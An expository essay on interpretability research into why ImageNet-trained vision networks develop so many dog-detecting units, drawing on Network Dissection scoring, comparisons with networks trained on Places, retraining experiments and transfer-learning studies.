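Even a complete list would not give a definitive count of dog features. Shi and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can split one of a network's features into several. They can also fail to separate features. In one case, hugofry trained a sparse autoencoder on the image-recognition part of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. A commenter on that work observed that its dog features mix many breeds, much more than features for other classes mix their labels. An autoencoder with more features, or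 a different limit on how many can be active, might divide the same dogs differently. A count of dog features would therefore be most useful for comparing networks, with the same autoencoder settings for each.

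## Networks trained on objects and networks trained on scenes

If InceptionV1 has dog neurons because ImageNet has dog classes, a network trained on photographs without dog labels should have fewer of them. Researchers at MIT made roughly this comparison in 2017, three years before *Zoom In*. They used Places, a collection of photographs labeled by scene, such as kitchen, living room or coast. One version has 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories, and another has 1.6 million in 365. None of the categories is a dog breed.

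### Scoring a unit against labelled objects

Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT wanted to label thousands of neurons, which they call units, without having people look at each one. Their method, introduced in *Network Dissection*, compares every unit with Broden, a set of photographs with outlines of the objects, parts and materials in them. Broden has 63,305 photographs and 1,197 concepts, according to the workshop slides *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues.

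For each unit *k*, a program finds the level of activity that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the photographs. It enlarges the unit's map to the size of the photograph *x* and marks the region M_k(x) where the activity is above that level. It then compares this region with L_c(x), the region labelled with concept *c*:

IoU_k,c = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

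IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a dog takes up 1,000 pixels of a photograph and a unit is active over 600 pixels, 200 of them on the dog. Together the two regions cover 1,000 + 600 − 200 = 1,400 pixels, so the IoU is 200/1,400, or about 0.14. The actual score is the total overlap across many photographs divided by the total combined area. A unit counts as a detector if its highest IoU for any label is above 0.04, and it gets only that label.

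This threshold is lenient. With the same dog and the same active region, an overlap of 62 pixels would be enough, even though about 90% of the active region would be outside the dog. But the 0.5% rule keeps scores low even for very good detectors. If dogs cover 2% of the labelled area, a unit that is active only on dogs can cover at most a quarter of them, so its IoU can't exceed 0.25. A unit that was active at random positions would score about 0.004, a tenth of the threshold.

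Bau and colleagues also showed in an experiment that the threshold is not so low that almost any pattern of activity passes. They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a Places-trained AlexNet with 256 random combinations of them. The combinations carried the same information, but the number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. With a threshold that low, the number should have stayed about the same.

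The labels are less reliable. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), 75% of raters' votes on the program's object labels for AlexNet's last convolutional layer were favourable, compared with 90% for labels written by people. Gale and colleagues found that units that pass this test had poor hit rates and many false alarms. The program can also label an animal unit differently than people do. In an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, it chose "cat" for a unit that people had described as detecting animal faces. Its counts of dog units are therefore rough, but it applies the same rule to every network, and Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks remains stable when the threshold changes.

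### The most common detectors

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba applied the method to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and of ResNet-152, a much deeper and wider network. They trained each architecture once on ImageNet and once on Places.

| Network | Training data | Object detectors | Kinds of object detected | Most frequent detector |
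|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | Dog |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 | Water |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | Dog |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 774 | 84 | Airplane |

Dogs have the most detectors of any object in both ImageNet networks, but not in either Places network. The published chart shows the count for each object as a bar without a number. The scale for the ImageNet ResNet runs to 150, so the tallest bar, for dogs, probably represents more than 100 detectors. In the Places ResNet, dogs rank ninth, after airplanes, trains, mountains, cars, beds, bottles, houses and buses. Each of those eight objects has at least as many detectors as dogs do, so at most a ninth of the 774 detectors, or 86, can be for dogs.

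Researchers have counted the dog units in one ImageNet network. In 2014, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues showed workers 60 image segments for each unit of this AlexNet-style network and asked them to name the common theme. They reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that 23 of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage detected dogs or parts of dogs. That is 9% of the units, slightly less than the 11.8% of classes that are dogs. Nobody has published such a count for InceptionV1.

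The number of classes explains the order of the other objects less well. In the ImageNet ResNet, the order after dogs is cats, airplanes, cars, horses and birds. ImageNet has 59 classes of birds and one of ordinary horses, the sorrel, so if classes alone set the number of detectors, birds would come second. The scoring may partly explain why they don't. A unit's active region covers about 0.5% of the total area, so for a concept that covers less than 0.02%, even a region that includes every example would score below 0.04. This puts concepts that are small or rare in Broden at a disadvantage, and birds are often small.

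The network's design also affects which detectors form and how many. AlexNet and ResNet were trained on the same scene photographs, but AlexNet's most frequent detector is for water and ResNet's is for airplanes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also found that adding batch normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in a Places-trained AlexNet, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer gave many more concepts their own detector, with about the same accuracy. Superposition would explain this if the narrower layer had too little room for its concepts, but widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new ones.

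The influence of the training data grows with depth. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places. They ran about 200,000 images, roughly half from ImageNet and half scenes, through both networks and looked at the 100 that activated each layer most. In an early layer, 55 of the 100 came from ImageNet for the ImageNet network, compared with 47 for the Places network. Near the output, the figures were 78 and 24. This fits with InceptionV1, where no recognisable animal parts appear before layer 4a.

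DeepDream, a program that Google engineers released in 2015, made this dependence visible to the public. It repeatedly alters a photograph to strengthen whatever a chosen layer responds to. A GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet often turns clouds and trees into dog faces, while one trained on Places tends to produce buildings and landscapes. The pictures also depend on the starting photograph and the layer, so they can't replace a count of detectors.

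### Retraining on the other dataset

The ImageNet and Places networks above started from different random weights and were compared only after training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues therefore took an AlexNet trained on one dataset and tracked its individual units while retraining it on the other.

When a network trained on ImageNet was retrained on Places, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. Its best label changed first to "white" and then to "crystalline" before it settled on waterfalls. Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pasture and corral. When a network trained on Places was retrained on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors, including one that had previously matched hair.

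These changes are stronger evidence for the influence of the dataset than the comparison of finished networks, because the same units changed when the training data did. But the study presents selected examples and doesn't report how many dog units the network had before and after. It also lacks a control network trained for longer on the original dataset, which would show how often labels change with further training alone.

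After retraining, just over half of the 256 units still detected the same concept (139 for Places and 135 for ImageNet). Of the 117 that changed after retraining on Places, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with a similar colour and 13 to a similar type of object. The other eight had no clear connection with what they had detected before. Retraining thus mostly adapted existing detectors, as with the white dog and the white water.

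The figure of 117 may overstate the change. It includes every unit that didn't keep its concept, including any that never matched a concept well. For those units, a small change in the weights could be enough to change which label fits best. In the same layer of an AlexNet, people found only 194 of the 256 units interpretable.

The retrained networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on the new dataset from scratch. Some of the units that kept their concept might not have appeared in a network trained from scratch. If so, two networks can do the same task about equally well with different detectors, depending on what they learned earlier. Zhou, Bau and colleagues don't compare the two sets of units one by one, so the size of this effect is unknown.

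### Dog units without dog breeds

Networks trained on Places also have good dog detectors, which is the clearest difficulty for the dataset explanation. In a GoogLeNet trained on the 365 scene categories, unit 4e:750 detects dogs with an IoU of 0.203, about five times the threshold. Unit 4e:225 responds to both dogs and horses and has an IoU of 0.152 for dogs. This network is a separately trained version of InceptionV1, so its unit numbers don't correspond to those in the OpenAI work.

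Other network designs trained on Places also have dog detectors. The best in ResNet-152 scores 0.216, and the best in VGG-16 scores 0.205. Bau and colleagues show the two best units in each network for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes. Of the ten units shown for GoogLeNet, 4e:750 has the highest score. It scores well above the best house unit, at 0.137, although houses would seem more important for recognising scenes.

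A network can therefore learn to detect dogs even if none of its classes is a dog breed. Detecting dogs may still help it predict the correct label, because the 365 scene categories include outdoor kennels and pet shops, and a dog in the picture is good evidence for either. Bau and colleagues write on their project page that many units respond to objects "not directly represented in the training set", meaning that the labels name only scenes.

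A single unit's score also doesn't show how many dog units a network has. One general dog unit might be enough to recognise a kennel, but telling a basset hound from a bloodhound requires details that such a unit could ignore. The evidence from Places therefore counts against the claim that dog detectors exist only because of ImageNet's dog breeds, but it is compatible with the weaker claim in *Zoom In* that the breeds explain why an ImageNet network has so many dog detectors.

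### Four possible causes

ImageNet differs from Places in four ways that could each produce more dog neurons. It has more photographs of dogs, more dog classes and finer differences between those classes, and its photographs usually have one object as the subject. Because all four differences are present at once, comparing networks trained on the two datasets doesn't separate their effects.

The number of photographs and the number of classes are especially hard to separate because ImageNet's classes are similar in size. The 118 dog breeds have some 151,000 photographs. According to *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), cars have 12,455 photographs in ten classes, so dogs have about 12 times as many photographs and classes.

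In 2014, Zhou and colleagues used 8,220 scene photographs with every object labelled to study a network trained on Places. For each object, they counted the units that detect it, how often it appears, and the scene categories for which it is the best single clue, a measure of its usefulness. The number of units had a correlation of 0.54 with the object's frequency and 0.84 with its usefulness.

An object can be common in photographs of a scene without being very useful for recognising it. The researchers removed objects from photographs one at a time for as long as the network still recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms but the wall in only 28%, although nearly every bedroom has visible walls. Frequent objects are often useful too, so the correlations don't separate the two causes, but they suggest that many photographs of dogs would not be enough to produce dog detectors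 if dogs didn't help the network predict the labels.

Networks trained without labels also suggest that a network's detectors depend on its training task. Zhou, Bau and colleagues examined AlexNets trained on tasks such as colouring grey photographs or putting shuffled pieces of a photograph in order. The original versions of both tasks used ImageNet's photographs, including those of dogs, but ignored the classes. These networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The tasks date from 2015 to 2017, so newer ways of training without labels may give different results. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, a later study of networks that predict activity in the visual cortex, likewise attributes the networks' features to the responses they were trained to match.

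ImageNet has many photographs of cars, but it sorts them into only broad classes, such as "sports car", whereas it sorts dogs by breed. Stanford Cars, another dataset, has fewer photographs of cars but divides them into 196 classes by make, model and year. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* found that training on ImageNet first improved accuracy on Stanford Cars only marginally. If the number of photographs were what mattered, the improvement should have been large. The gain was also marginal on a similar dataset of aircraft, where accuracy was 89.0% with ImageNet training and 88.8% without.

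This suggests that a network doesn't learn much about the differences between car models from photographs with broad labels. The evidence is indirect, because a network can also learn those differences from the new dataset alone. The study also measured accuracy, not the number of car units, so it doesn't show that fine labels would have created more of them.

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros trained networks on different subsets of ImageNet, varying the number of photographs, the number of classes, the balance between the two and how finely the classes divided the same objects. They then tested how useful the resulting features were for other visual tasks, and found that most of the changes made little difference.

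This result can be reconciled with the view that the classes determine the features, because performance on other tasks is a crude measure of what a network has learned. PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark for such tests, has a single dog class, so a network could lose every feature that distinguishes a beagle from a foxhound without doing much worse. Huh and colleagues did not count the units that detect each kind of object. Applying Network Dissection to their networks trained on broad and fine classes would connect the two lines of work.

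A more specific version of their experiment would merge the 118 breeds into one "dog" class without changing the photographs, so that telling breeds apart would no longer help the network classify them. If most of the dog units disappeared, the breed labels would be responsible. To separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of how finely they divide dogs, researchers could instead keep all 118 breeds but remove most of the photographs of each, or replace the breeds with a few that look very different.

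The last possible cause, the choice of photographs, has received the least attention. People usually photograph dogs from close up, so a dog fills much of an ImageNet picture, whereas a dog in a Places picture is often a small part of a scene. In the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, units in the last convolutional stage of both networks responded to a region about 70 pixels across, roughly a third of the image's width. A region of that size might hold only a dog's head in a close-up but the whole dog in a scene. The choice of photographs could therefore affect whether a network learns to detect snouts and ears or entire dogs, even with identical labels. Cropping the ImageNet photographs differently, or pasting the same dogs into larger scenes at a smaller size, would test this.
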